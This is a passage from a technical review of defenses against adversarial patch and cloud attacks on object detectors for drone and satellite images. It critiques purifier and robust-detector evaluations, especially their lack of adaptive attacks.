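Pathak and colleagues removed every vehicle that covered less than 0.1% of the image, so that the remaining ones had room for a patch. In a 640 × 640 pixel image, 0.1% is about 410 pixels, or a square 20 pixels wide. A patch on a vehicle of that size measures about 9 × 9 pixels.

This calculation assumes they stretched each image to a square. If they padded it with gray borders, as Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas did, the cutoff for a widescreen image would be about 230 pixels, or 15 × 15. Either way, the test excluded the smallest targets. An object 12.7 pixels wide, the average in AI-TOD-v2, covers about 160 pixels. About 90% of the images remained, but Pathak and colleagues don't say how many vehicles they removed.

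The missing vehicles are probably the hardest to restore, because they contribute least to the pixel loss and give the autoencoder fewer visible pixels from which to infer the hidden part. A patch that covers a fifth of a 160-pixel vehicle leaves about 130 pixels visible. The results therefore apply to drones that fly fairly low and provide little evidence about satellite images.

The evaluation also used a single patch size, although an attacker can choose any size. In the earlier paper, increasing the patch from 20% to 30% of the box raised the success rate against cars from 41% to 78%. A larger patch also leaves the autoencoder less of the vehicle to work from, and how well it would perform in that case is unknown.

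### Toy vehicles in the laboratory

For a physical test, Pathak and colleagues photographed 1:50 scale toy vehicles from heights of 1 to 6 feet, equivalent to 50 to 300 feet (15 to 90 meters) for real ones. They fine-tuned a small YOLOv5 detector on about a hundred of these images, printed patches optimized to hide the cars, and laid them on the toys.

The paper shows one example, in which the patch hides a car from the detector and the detector finds the car again after the autoencoder has processed the image. The paper calls this a proof of concept, which is fair, because it gives no success rate for the other images and no result for a printed control patch. One image can't show whether the autoencoder works reliably on printed patches.

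Wang, Lau and colleagues ran a more informative test with toy vehicles, filming three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors to study motion blur. A printed patch reduced the fine-tuned detector's average confidence from 0.95 to 0.23. They had no printed control patch either, so occlusion alone may explain part of that drop.

### An attack through the autoencoder

The autoencoder is an easy target for an adaptive attack. It makes no random choices, and it has no rounding step or hard mask that would block the gradient. The attacker can treat the autoencoder $g$ and the detector $f$ as one network and optimize the patch $p$ through both:

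$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\,s\big(f(g(A(x,\,t(p))))\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is a random change of size, angle or lighting, $A$ pastes the changed patch onto the vehicles in image $x$, and $s$ is the detector's confidence in those vehicles. The attacker can add the usual terms for printable colors and smoothness. Pathak and colleagues' own attack has the same form without $g$, so their code would need only a small change. The gradient is exact, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA and, as before, needs EOT only for the viewing conditions. Liao and colleagues' denoiser for classifiers had the same properties, and an attack of this kind reduced its accuracy to zero.

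The optimization could succeed by finding a pattern that the autoencoder leaves in place. Pathak and colleagues warn that patterns unlike the training textures will probably escape the defense. Consistent with this, the autoencoder helped least against the gray patches, which have no texture. Alternatively, the patch could cause the autoencoder to damage the rest of the vehicle in the image. The network redraws every pixel, and each output pixel depends on a wide area of the input, so a patch on the roof can change the hood and windshield, which the attacker could not alter without the autoencoder.

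Keeping the weights secret would probably not help much. VisDrone and the texture collection are public, and the paper describes the network, so an attacker could train a copy and use it to optimize the patch. Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet's secret autoencoders this way.

How far the ASR would rise is harder to estimate. If the attacker regained the full effect of the pattern while the autoencoder kept its small gain against covering, the figures for the two controls imply an ASR of roughly 73% to 77%. This is a guess based on averages, and an attack that made the autoencoder hinder detection of the vehicle could exceed it. However, a single printable pattern that has to work on many vehicles is harder to optimize than a perturbation made for one image.

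The original May 2024 version of the paper by Pathak and colleagues contains no such attack, and the abstract of their September 2025 revision doesn't mention one. Nobody else appears to have published one. The drop from 84% to 59% is therefore evidence of protection only against attackers who don't know about the autoencoder.

### Accuracy on images without patches

The 2024 paper also gives no detection score for clean images processed by the autoencoder. Its clean-image scores, an AP of 54% to 61% depending on the detector, are for the detectors alone. The omission is serious because the autoencoder redraws every frame, including clean ones.

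There are two reasons to expect some loss. First, the pixel loss tolerates slight blurring, which matters most for small vehicles, though the U-Net's shortcuts should limit the blurring by carrying fine detail past the narrow part of the network. Second, the training procedure pastes a texture onto the labeled vehicles. If it does so for all of them, the network never learns to leave an unpatched vehicle alone, and might repaint a sunroof or a truck's cargo as if it were a patch.

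A test of a much cruder autoencoder suggests what can go wrong. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one on 999 ground-level photographs of vehicles from COCO. It has a single encoding layer, which halves the image's width and height, and no shortcut connections. They trained it only to copy clean images. For the attack, they used a natural-looking noise pattern without optimizing it against the detector, so it was weaker than a typical ordinary attack.

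| Ground-level vehicle photographs | mAP (%) | AP at an IoU of 0.5 (%) | AP at an IoU of 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Attacked | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Attacked, with the autoencoder | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered about 5% of the lost mAP. At the stricter IoU threshold it made detection slightly worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to the loss of detail that the detector needs to place boxes accurately. They also report no score on clean images with the autoencoder on, and acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows about it.

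### Later defenses for drone images

The closest successor is *OD-SHIELD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Its convolutional autoencoder also works with any detector, but it detects and removes anomalous regions before reconstructing them. The paper tests it on COCO, VisDrone and Argoverse, a collection of street scenes for self-driving cars. The abstract reports an advantage of 13% to 47% over existing defenses on COCO, gives no figure for VisDrone and mentions no attack through the autoencoder. *Segment and Recover* (2025) also cleans the image before detection, without training an additional model, and targets patches whose size, position and angle change as the camera moves.

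Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, replace the detector with Ad_YOLO+ instead of purifying the images, because they consider preprocessing too slow for a drone that has to follow a moving target. The "adaptive" patches in their tests change size and position to stay on the vehicle. Gu et al. optimized these patches against standard YOLOv5 detectors, so the results don't show how Ad_YOLO+ would fare against an attacker who targets it.

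Wang, Lau and colleagues did run attacks that take the defense into account. Like Pathak and colleagues' method, theirs, ARMOR, trains with harmless patches, but it trains the detector itself. They paste random noise patches onto the cars in the training images. For part of the training, they also black out everything outside the labeled boxes so that the detector relies on the cars rather than their surroundings. The table shows the average confidence in cars on 63 overhead test images of one street.

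| Training of the detector | No patch | Patch optimized against the original detector | Patch optimized against the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Retraining with random patches alone helped much less against the attacker who knew the retrained detector. The autoencoder may have the same weakness because its training also relies on harmless patches, although a detector and an autoencoder may learn different things from them. The strongest of several further attacks reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

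Wang, Lau and colleagues also tested purifiers on the same images, including JPEG compression and the patch remover PAD, but not Pathak and colleagues' autoencoder. Under patches optimized against the fine-tuned detector, average confidence with these purifiers was at most 0.30. The patches were optimized without the cleaning stage, which made the test easier than ARMOR's, yet the purifiers still did worse.

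ARMOR requires access to the detector's weights and several hundred labeled images from the site, which many buyers of a finished detector don't have. On the unfamiliar footage of moving toy cars without patches, its average confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

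## A network that removes adversarial cloud

Clouds are common in satellite images, so an analyst may not suspect a perturbation that looks like one. In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023) build such an attack, AdvCloud, and train a purifier, DefenseNet, to remove the adversarial cloud. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021) had already fooled image classifiers with synthetic haze in *AdvHaze*.

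DefenseNet was evaluated on salient object detection, so none of its scores concern bounding boxes. The detection model returns a map the size of the image, where each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 that estimates whether it belongs to a prominent object. Two ships moored side by side may appear as a single blob. *Nested Network with Two-Stream Pyramid for Salient Object Detection* (2019) notes that the correct map is empty for some scenes, such as desert or thick forest.

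### How the attack makes its cloud

The attack begins with ordinary synthetic cloud. It generates random noise at several scales, enlarges each layer to the size of the image and adds the layers up, giving the finer ones less weight. The result is a cloud mask $M$, which it blends with the clean image $I$:

$$\hat{I} = I \odot E \odot (1-M) + M$$

Brightness and cloud thickness $M$ both range from 0 to 1, with $M = 0$ for clear air and $M = 1$ for opaque white cloud. The exposure matrix $E$ brightens or darkens the ground under the cloud and starts at 1 everywhere. With $E = 1$, a ground pixel of brightness 0.40 under cloud of thickness 0.30 becomes 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.30 = 0.58.

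The attacker then adjusts $E$ and $M$ separately at every pixel, in ten gradient steps. $M$ may move by 0.03 (about 8 brightness levels) and $E$ by 0.06. If both reach their upper limits, the pixel in the example rises to 0.614, about 9 levels brighter than under ordinary cloud. To keep the image looking natural, Sun and colleagues also train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell attacked cloudy images from ordinary cloudy ones. The attacker solves

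$$\max_{E,M}\; J\big(\phi(\hat{I}),\,y\big) - L_D\big(\hat{I},\, I_c\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the detection model, $y$ the correct map, $J$ the detection loss and $I_c$ an ordinary cloudy image. $L_D$ is high when the discriminator tells the two images apart, so subtracting it penalizes changes that look artificial.

Most of the artificial cloud in AdvCloud's images is not adversarial. Judging by the image-quality scores that Sun and colleagues report, the ordinary cloud changes a typical pixel by roughly 80 brightness levels, and the attack changes it by about 4 more, compared with about 5 for PGD on the same cloudy images.

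Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), who propose a rival attack in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, object that these clouds cover the whole image and contain unnatural noise. AdvCloud's method gives some support to the complaint about noise, because only the discriminator discourages neighboring pixels from changing in opposite directions. JPEG compression undid nearly two-thirds of the damage that AdvCloud caused beyond that of ordinary cloud. It also removed most of FogFool's effect.

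### DefenseNet and its training images

DefenseNet is a convolutional network with six residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. A shortcut also connects the network's input to its output, so the network only has to learn what to change in the image. A second version replaces this design with FFA-Net, an existing network for removing haze from photographs.

Training repeats two steps:

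1. The program runs AdvCloud on the training images, using DAFNet, a salient object detection model for overhead images, as the target.
2. It makes a second copy of each attacked image with random noise added to the exposure and the cloud mask. DefenseNet cleans both copies, and the program updates its weights.

With $I'$ and $I'_g$ as the cleaned versions of the attacked image and its noisy copy, the loss is

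$$L = \lVert I' - I\rVert_1 + \lVert I'_g - I\rVert_1 + 0.1\,\lVert I' - I'_g\rVert_1$$

The first two terms pull both outputs toward the original cloud-free image, so DefenseNet learns to remove ordinary cloud along with the attack. The third term penalizes differences between the two outputs. The loss compares only pixels and does not use DAFNet's output. Liao and colleagues found that classifiers amplify the small errors left by denoisers trained this way.

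Removing the noisy copies lowered DAFNet's score from 0.823 to 0.703 on images attacked with AdvCloud and then cleaned, even though DefenseNet had trained on that attack.

### Scores under attack

Sun and colleagues used EORSSD, a set of 2,000 overhead images, 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. According to *Beyond Global Scanning* (2025), it covers ships, aircraft, cars, buildings, islands, roads and water, and includes both satellite images and lower-resolution aerial ones. Sun and colleagues' main metric is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall like F1, but over pixels. They also report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average difference between the predicted and correct maps at each pixel, and a score for structural similarity.

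DAFNet's F-measure was 0.905 on clean images and 0.825 under ordinary cloud. The table shows the results of adding attacks to the cloudy images. VMIFGSM is an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method that smooths the gradient over steps and nearby images.

| Attack on DAFNet (F-measure) | No purifier | JPEG | FFA-Net | DefenseNet | DefenseNet, FFA-Net version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
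| Fast gradient sign method | 0.288 | 0.508 | 0.599 | 0.647 | 0.700 |
| PGD | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.686 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| VMIFGSM | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 0.534 |
| AdvCloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Average of all six attacks tested | 0.183 | 0.437 | 0.537 | 0.574 | 0.688 |

Against AdvCloud, DefenseNet restored DAFNet's score to about its level under ordinary cloud. It did much worse against some attacks it wasn't trained on. Under VMIFGSM, the MAE rose from 0.050 without a purifier to 0.076 with DefenseNet, so the map was worse by that measure. DefenseNet also raised the error under two related attacks, although the FFA-Net version lowered it under all three.

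### Detection models that DefenseNet had not trained with

Sun and colleagues also placed DefenseNet in front of three other detection models without retraining it. They reused the adversarial images made to attack DAFNet.

| Model (F-measure) | Clean | Ordinary cloud | AdvCloud | AdvCloud, with DefenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFNet | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.257 | 0.823 |
| BASNet | 0.807 | 0.727 | 0.640 | 0.750 |
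| U²-Net | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.764 |
| RRNet | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.837 |

DefenseNet helped all three models, but the attack had had little effect on them. For U²-Net, AdvCloud lowered the score by only 0.067 more than ordinary cloud did, and DefenseNet then raised it by 0.214, so at least two-thirds of that gain must come from removing ordinary cloud. This is good evidence that one cloud remover can serve several models, but little evidence of robustness, because an attacker with U²-Net's weights would attack it directly, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

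Some scores for the other attacks also look like copying errors. For one attack, BASNet and RRNet have the same scores when defended by DefenseNet, on all three metrics and to four decimal places. The AdvCloud scores in the table above don't have this problem. The four models tested include none of the eight newer ones that *ORSIFlow* (2026) compares on EORSSD.

### What the attacker knew

The attacker had DAFNet's weights, the discriminator and the correct map for each image, but never used DefenseNet, so none of the six attacks was adaptive. Sun and colleagues call the result against AdvCloud a "white-box defense", meaning that DefenseNet's training included that attack. Readers used to the standard meaning could easily mistake this for an adaptive test.

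The training procedure invites a similar misreading. It alternates between attacking and defending, as adversarial training does, but the attack step always targets DAFNet alone and takes no account of how DefenseNet has changed since the last round. An adaptive attacker would put DefenseNet, $g_\theta$, inside the loss:

$$\max_{E,M}\; J\big(\phi(g_\theta(\hat{I})),\,y\big) - L_D\big(\hat{I},\, I_c\big)$$

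The gradient is exact, as with Pathak and colleagues' autoencoder, and the existing attack code would need only a small change. Athalye and Carlini defeated the guided denoiser this way.

Networks that remove haze are also easy to attack themselves. Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, tested six of them, including the FFA-Net design that DefenseNet's stronger version uses, on ground-level photographs. Their attack was designed to degrade the restored image. Judging by the reported quality scores, FFA-Net's typical error on one set of outdoor scenes was about 8 brightness levels without an attack. A perturbation of at most 2 levels raised it to about 32, while random noise of up to 8 levels raised it only to about 12. An attacker could use this amplification to mislead the detection model instead of degrading the image.

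Training on attacked images may have made DefenseNet somewhat harder to exploit than FFA-Net was in that test, but those attacks never targeted DefenseNet itself. Gui and colleagues trained four dehazing networks on attacks aimed at the networks themselves. This reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, and it slightly worsened dehazing on most unattacked images. The obvious next experiment would be to train DefenseNet the same way.

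A tester could also use an attack that doesn't need gradients. The attack by Ma and colleagues controls a cloud's shape and thickness through a few dozen numbers, and searches for values that make a scene classifier fail, using only the classifier's output probabilities. On UC Merced aerial images, it fooled eight classifiers 91% of the time on average, with about 207 queries per success. The same search could run against DefenseNet and a detection model together if it used a loss suited to salient object maps.

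### Images that nobody has attacked

Sun and colleagues tested the purifiers on images with ordinary cloud. DAFNet's F-measure fell from 0.825 to 0.775 with DefenseNet and rose slightly to 0.832 with the FFA-Net version. They conclude that the defense keeps "strong performance on normal images". The results under cloud support this for the FFA-Net version, but less so for DefenseNet.

The basic version scored higher on attacked images (0.823) than on ordinary cloudy ones. Its training data included no unattacked cloudy images, so it may have learned to correct for traces of AdvCloud that ordinary cloud lacks.

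They also did not test either version on cloud-free images, the kind an operator most wants to use. Every training image had cloud over it, so DefenseNet never had to learn to leave a clear image unchanged. It could, for example, mistake pale concrete for thin cloud and darken it.

Dehazing tests on street photographs suggest that a purifier can either lower or raise a detector's accuracy on clear images. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) found that adding a dehazing network tuned for fog lowered one detector's mAP on clear images from 56.4% to 49.0%, while a simpler dehazing network raised it to 68.1%. They suggest estimating the haze first and cleaning only the images that need it. That would protect clear images, but an attacker might then keep the cloud thin enough to avoid triggering the purifier.

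### Erased and invented objects

Thick cloud removes information that no purifier can recover from the same image. If a car is 40 brightness levels lighter than the road, cloud that leaves a tenth of the contrast shrinks the difference to 4 levels. AdvCloud's limits allow an attacker to darken the car's pixels by just over 4 levels, enough to make them match the road.

Even without an attack, DefenseNet's loss favors erasing rare objects, because it measures absolute difference, which is smallest on average when the output is the median of the plausible values. If a faint spot was a car in three training images out of ten and bare road in the other seven, the best output is bare road. The network can also add objects that aren't there, for example a boat if it has learned that pale shapes beside a pier are usually boats. Networks designed to produce realistic, sharp images may invent more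 detail. *CHEM* (2025), which measures invented detail in processed images, cites a theoretical result that better-looking restorations come with greater uncertainty.

The EORSSD tests could hardly reveal either error for small vehicles. DAFNet works on images shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, and some images in the dataset's predecessor are 1,264 pixels wide. At that scale, a car 12.7 pixels long would shrink to under 3 pixels. Even if a car covering 3 × 6 pixels were missing from the map, the image's MAE would rise by only 0.0003.

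Tests on box detectors are more useful evidence. *HazyDet* (2024) tested nine dehazing methods on drone images, using a detector trained on clear images. On real haze, the detector's mAP was 21.5% without dehazing. The methods changed mAP by −1.9 to +2.7 points, and FFA-Net added 0.5. Training the same type of detector on hazy images raised mAP to 33.4%. Pixel accuracy was again a poor guide to detection, since the method that helped most had the third-lowest pixel accuracy.

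Dehazing can do better than this. In *A feature-supervised generative adversarial network for environmental monitoring during hazy days* (2020), dehazing raised mAP on overhead images from 48.3% to 59.1%, with marked gains for small vehicles. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, finds that the benefit depends heavily on the task and on the images used to train the model that receives the dehazed images.

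A cloud remover could at least mark the areas where its reconstruction is uncertain. *UnCRtainTS* (2023) combines satellite images of the same place from several dates and estimates an uncertainty for every restored pixel, so an operator can flag poor reconstructions. Earlier images can show what a road looks like under the cloud, but not whether a car was on it when the cloudy image was taken. The uncertainty estimates can also fail on inputs unlike the training data, which an attacker could search for. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that invented detail may appear with high confidence on such inputs.

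## Reconstructing clean features inside the detector

The drone autoencoder and DefenseNet clean an image before it reaches the detector, and their designers optimized the attacks against the detector alone. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Object Detector with Consistency Regularization in Remote Sensing Images*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) instead built the cleaning into the detector. The detector learns to reconstruct the clean image from its own internal features, and they trained the whole network on attacked images. This is not strictly a purifier, because the operator has to replace the detector, but it is a rare case in which the designers of a defense for overhead imagery attacked the cleaning and the detection together.

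The design extends RobustDet, which Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. Both start from SSD, an older detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, and modify the early layers that turn pixels into features.

### Convolution that depends on the image

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. In ordinary adversarial training, the same kernels have to work for clean and attacked images. Dong and colleagues found that training on attacked images usually increased the loss on clean ones, and vice versa. They blame this conflict for the large drop in detectors' clean accuracy after adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, an earlier method, MTD, lowered SSD's clean mAP from 77.5% to 48.0%.

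RobustDet instead keeps several sets of kernels and mixes them separately for each image. A side network, the discriminator, learns to tell attacked images from clean ones and outputs a weight $\pi_i$ for each set $\theta_i$. The layer then uses the kernels

$$\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(x)\,\theta_i$$

Suppose a kernel entry is 0.5 in the first of two sets and −0.3 in the second. If the discriminator weights the sets 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean image, the entry becomes 0.42. If it weights them 0.2 and 0.8 for an attacked image, the entry becomes −0.14, so the layer processes the two images differently.

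Li, Fang and colleagues refine the mixing by weighting each input channel, each output channel and each position within a kernel, as well as each set of kernels. A layer calculates these weights by averaging every input channel over the whole image and passing the averages through a small network. This version has 41.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 114.7 million for RobustDet's convolution. Their loss has no discriminator term, so the layers have to learn the difference between clean and attacked images indirectly.

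### The decoder and its two losses

A decoder network rebuilds an image from the features that the modified layers produce. The target is always the clean image, even when the input was attacked, which pushes the early layers to discard the perturbation. With $x$ as the clean image and $x_r$ as the reconstruction, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{det}} + 0.16\,\lVert x_r - x\rVert^2 + 5\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

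The first term is the usual detection loss, for both classes and box positions. The second compares pixels. The third, the consistency loss, compares the class probabilities that the detector predicts for the clean image and for the reconstruction. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two probability distributions lies from their average. The divergence is 0 when the predictions agree and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. If the detector gives a ship a probability of 0.9 in the clean image but only 0.5 in the reconstruction, and assigns the rest to background, the divergence is about 0.10.

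The consistency loss resembles the one Liao and colleagues used for their guided denoiser, which also learned to match predictions on clean images. Liao and colleagues generated their training attacks without accounting for the denoiser, whereas Li, Fang and colleagues generate theirs against the model they are training.

### Scores on overhead images

Li, Fang and colleagues tested the detector on three overhead datasets: HRSC, with ships in 1,061 satellite images; UCAS-AOD, with vehicles and planes in 1,510 aerial images; and DIOR, with 20 object classes in 23,463 images. They used three perturbation attacks. PGD ran for 20 steps, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels, and maximized either the classification loss or the location loss. CWA targets object classes evenly. DAG, which was designed for detectors, ran for 150 steps.

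The table gives the results on HRSC. MTD and CWAT are forms of adversarial training without a reconstruction stage.

| Detector on HRSC (mAP, %) | Clean | PGD on classes | PGD on locations | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, no defense | 83.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 29.7 |
| MTD | 71.1 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| CWAT | 73.5 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| RobustDet | 81.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
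| Li, Fang and colleagues | 83.3 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 19.5 |

The new detector beats RobustDet by 4.5 to 5.9 points under attack. It leads CWAT by only half a point under the two PGD attacks, which means little with 444 test images and no repeated runs, and CWAT does better under CWA. Its advantage over CWAT is clearer on clean images, where it scores almost 10 points higher and matches plain SSD.

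Under DAG, the undefended SSD outscores every defended detector. This reflects DAG's weakness more than SSD's robustness, since PGD lowers the same detector to 3.8%. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the fairest single figure for each detector is its lowest score, which is 15.4% for the new detector.

The other two datasets show a similar pattern. The attacked scores below are for PGD on the classification loss.

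| Detector (mAP, %) | UCAS-AOD, clean | UCAS-AOD, attacked | DIOR, clean | DIOR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, no defense | 81.2 | 1.4 | 53.9 | 0.2 |
| CWAT | 83.3 | 17.7 | 38.2 | 4.1 |
| RobustDet | 85.5 | 13.5 | 49.3 | 5.7 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | 85.3 | 17.9 | 51.6 | 7.2 |

On UCAS-AOD, the new detector and CWAT again score nearly the same under attack. On DIOR, the new detector is better on both counts, but a score of 7.2% is of little use to an operator.

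### Conflicting figures

Most of the gains Li, Fang and colleagues report match their tables, apart from small errors. They give the improvement over RobustDet on clean HRSC images as both 2.29 and 2.21 points, and the tables support 2.29. For PASCAL VOC, they describe gains of 2.4 to 2.8 points under attack as improvements over undefended SSD, but these gains are over RobustDet.

A more serious conflict is that the complete method scores well below the version with only the consistency loss. When Li, Fang and colleagues added only this loss to RobustDet, mAP on HRSC under attack rose to between 23.5% and 49.4%, while clean mAP fell by 3 points. Adding only the new convolution raised mAP under attack to between 14.4% and 17.4%. The complete method contains both, yet it scores between 15.4% and 19.5% under attack.

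Either the new convolution cancels most of the benefit of the loss, or one of the tables is wrong or comes from a different setup. Li, Fang and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The lower figures are safer to use because the paper's overall conclusions are based on them and the gains on the other datasets are also small.

### Did the attacks go through the decoder?

They define each attack as maximizing the loss of the complete trained model. They also state that their settings match RobustDet's, and the test script that Dong and colleagues released attacks the trained model under evaluation. The attacks were therefore almost certainly adaptive, meaning that they targeted the defended detector rather than plain SSD.

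The decoder's role at test time is less clear. Li, Fang and colleagues write that detection uses the reconstructed features, which suggests that the decoder lies between the image and the boxes. If so, the attack gradient passes through it. RobustDet, however, uses its decoder only during training. The early layers predict a mean and a spread for every feature, and training draws random features from that range for both the decoder and the detector. At test time, Dong and colleagues use the predicted mean directly.

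The conclusion about the attack is the same whether or not the decoder runs at test time. If it runs, it is part of the model whose loss the attack maximizes. If it doesn't, the early layers do all the cleaning, and the gradient has to pass through them.

### The step size that broke RobustDet

An adaptive attack can still be too weak, as in the evaluation of RobustDet. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested RobustDet on PASCAL VOC with its released code and weights. They kept the attack budget at 8 brightness levels and changed only the PGD step size, from 8 levels to 2.

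| Detector on PASCAL VOC (mAP, %) | Clean | PGD on classes, originally reported | PGD on classes, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 22.4 | 21.0 |

The clean scores are from the retest, for which Li, Chen and Hu trained their own copies of MTD and CWAT. RobustDet scored slightly lower than plain SSD, which has no defense and scored 1.3% under the same attack.

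If PGD starts from the clean image and its step is as large as the 8-level budget, it can only leave a pixel unchanged or make it 8 levels darker or brighter. Steps of 2 allow nine possible values. Li, Chen and Hu found that RobustDet's discriminator recognized only large perturbations, and that a series of small changes could evade it. Once the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, the layers use kernels suited to clean images, which have little resistance to attack. Dong and colleagues had tried up to 20 steps and found their detector robust throughout, but their steps were too large to expose this weakness.

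Li, Fang and colleagues don't give their step size. If they copied RobustDet's settings exactly, as they state, they used 8, and their 15% to 19% on HRSC may be too high. Their layers also change with the input, so a gradual attack might steer those too. RobustDet's failure may not carry over to their method, though, because they don't use its discriminator and the version that failed the retest had no reconstruction. Rerunning the attack with steps of 2 would be an easy way to check.

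The same doubt applies to their result on PASCAL VOC, where the new detector scored 48.7% under a PGD attack on the classification loss. They compare this with the 45.9% that Dong and colleagues reported for RobustDet with reconstruction before the retest.

### Why the overhead scores are so low

Under attack, the new detector keeps nearly two-thirds of its clean score on PASCAL VOC but only 14% to 21% on the three overhead datasets. The VOC score may be inflated, but the paper describes the same attacks for all four datasets, so some of the difference is probably real.

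A shortage of training images may contribute. Wang, Lau and colleagues criticize RobustDet for needing extensive data, and HRSC has only 436 training images, compared with 16,551 in the standard VOC training set. But DIOR has 11,725 training images and the lowest scores.

Small objects are a likelier explanation for DIOR. Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO and attacked it with a budget of 4. AP fell from 40.7% to 22.2% for large objects and from 15.0% to 5.6% for small ones, a steeper relative drop. Image resizing may make this worse. RobustDet's released code uses a version of SSD that shrinks every image to 300 × 300 pixels. If Li, Fang and colleagues kept that size, a 20-pixel-long vehicle in an 800-pixel DIOR image would shrink to 7.5 pixels before detection.

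### Comparison with purifiers that faced only ordinary attacks

The score of 15% looks terrible beside the results for the tank cascade and DefenseNet, but those defenses faced much easier tests.

| Defense and task | Attack optimized against | Clean | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank cascade, YOLOv3 (AP, %) | Detector only | 68.6 | 0 | 66.5 |
| DefenseNet, salient objects (F-measure) | Detection model only | 0.905 | 0.257 | 0.823 |
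| Li, Fang and colleagues, ships (mAP, %) | Whole defended detector | 83.3 | 3.8 | 15.4 |

The first two defenses kept more than 90% of the clean score, and the third kept less than a fifth. The attacker's knowledge probably explains much of this gap, since other learned purifiers collapsed under adaptive attacks, but the table can't show how much. The cascade was tested against patches that were each designed to work on many tanks, while the ship detector was tested against perturbations fitted to each image. The detectors, tasks and datasets also differ, and the clean scores for the cascade and DefenseNet were measured without the purifier.

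Li, Fang and colleagues do not report testing their detector on perturbations optimized against plain SSD. That test would separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from these other differences. If the detector had scored close to 83%, the defense would have looked as good as the cascade under an ordinary attack, and the drop to 15.4% would have measured what the attacker gains from knowing about the defense.

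They conclude that robust detectors resist attacks to some extent, but that accuracy under attack is still too low for practical use. They also note that attacks on overhead objects often use patches, and they leave defenses against patches to future work. They give parameter counts but no running times.

### Later work on reconstruction and adversarial training

Li, Chen and Hu improved adversarial training more simply, by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC, this raised Faster R-CNN's clean mAP from 58.5% to 69.7%, and its mAP under a PGD attack on the classification loss from 19.0% to 32.2%. The method needed no decoder or special convolution, and many adversarially trained backbones are publicly available.

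*Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2024) combines this idea with reconstruction for overhead detection. During pretraining, the network has to fill in hidden parts of images while an attack perturbs them, which teaches it robust features before it learns to detect objects. The paper reports gains in clean accuracy and robustness on three datasets, whether or not adversarial training follows. If these gains hold up against attacks with well-chosen step sizes, reconstruction looks more useful in pretraining than in a decoder inside SSD.

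*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training without reconstruction. They train the detector on attacks that target classes, box positions and confidence scores together, and balance robustness across classes. They report a substantial improvement in mAP under PGD on DIOR, with high clean accuracy.

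*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses reconstruction to prepare training data for scene classification. A U-Net removes perturbations from attacked images to produce better samples for adversarial training, and a second component pushes similar-looking classes further apart. The paper reports better results than other defenses on two aerial scene datasets.

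*Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (2026) instead uses a soft mask to purify features inside the classifier, and reports superior results on three datasets against "known and unknown attacks". A "known" attack is usually one the defense trained on, so the tests may not have included an attack optimized through the mask.

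## Diffusion purification and its retesting with full gradients

A diffusion purifier trains only on clean images, unlike the ship detector in the previous section, which learned to resist attacks by training on them. The purifier is an image generator, often one already trained and released by someone else, and the defender can put it in front of any existing model. In 2022 it seemed to beat adversarial training even against an attacker who knew the whole system, but better attacks have since removed that advantage.

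All the evidence in this section comes from image classification, mostly on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and the larger ones in ImageNet. None of the tests used a detector or overhead images.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

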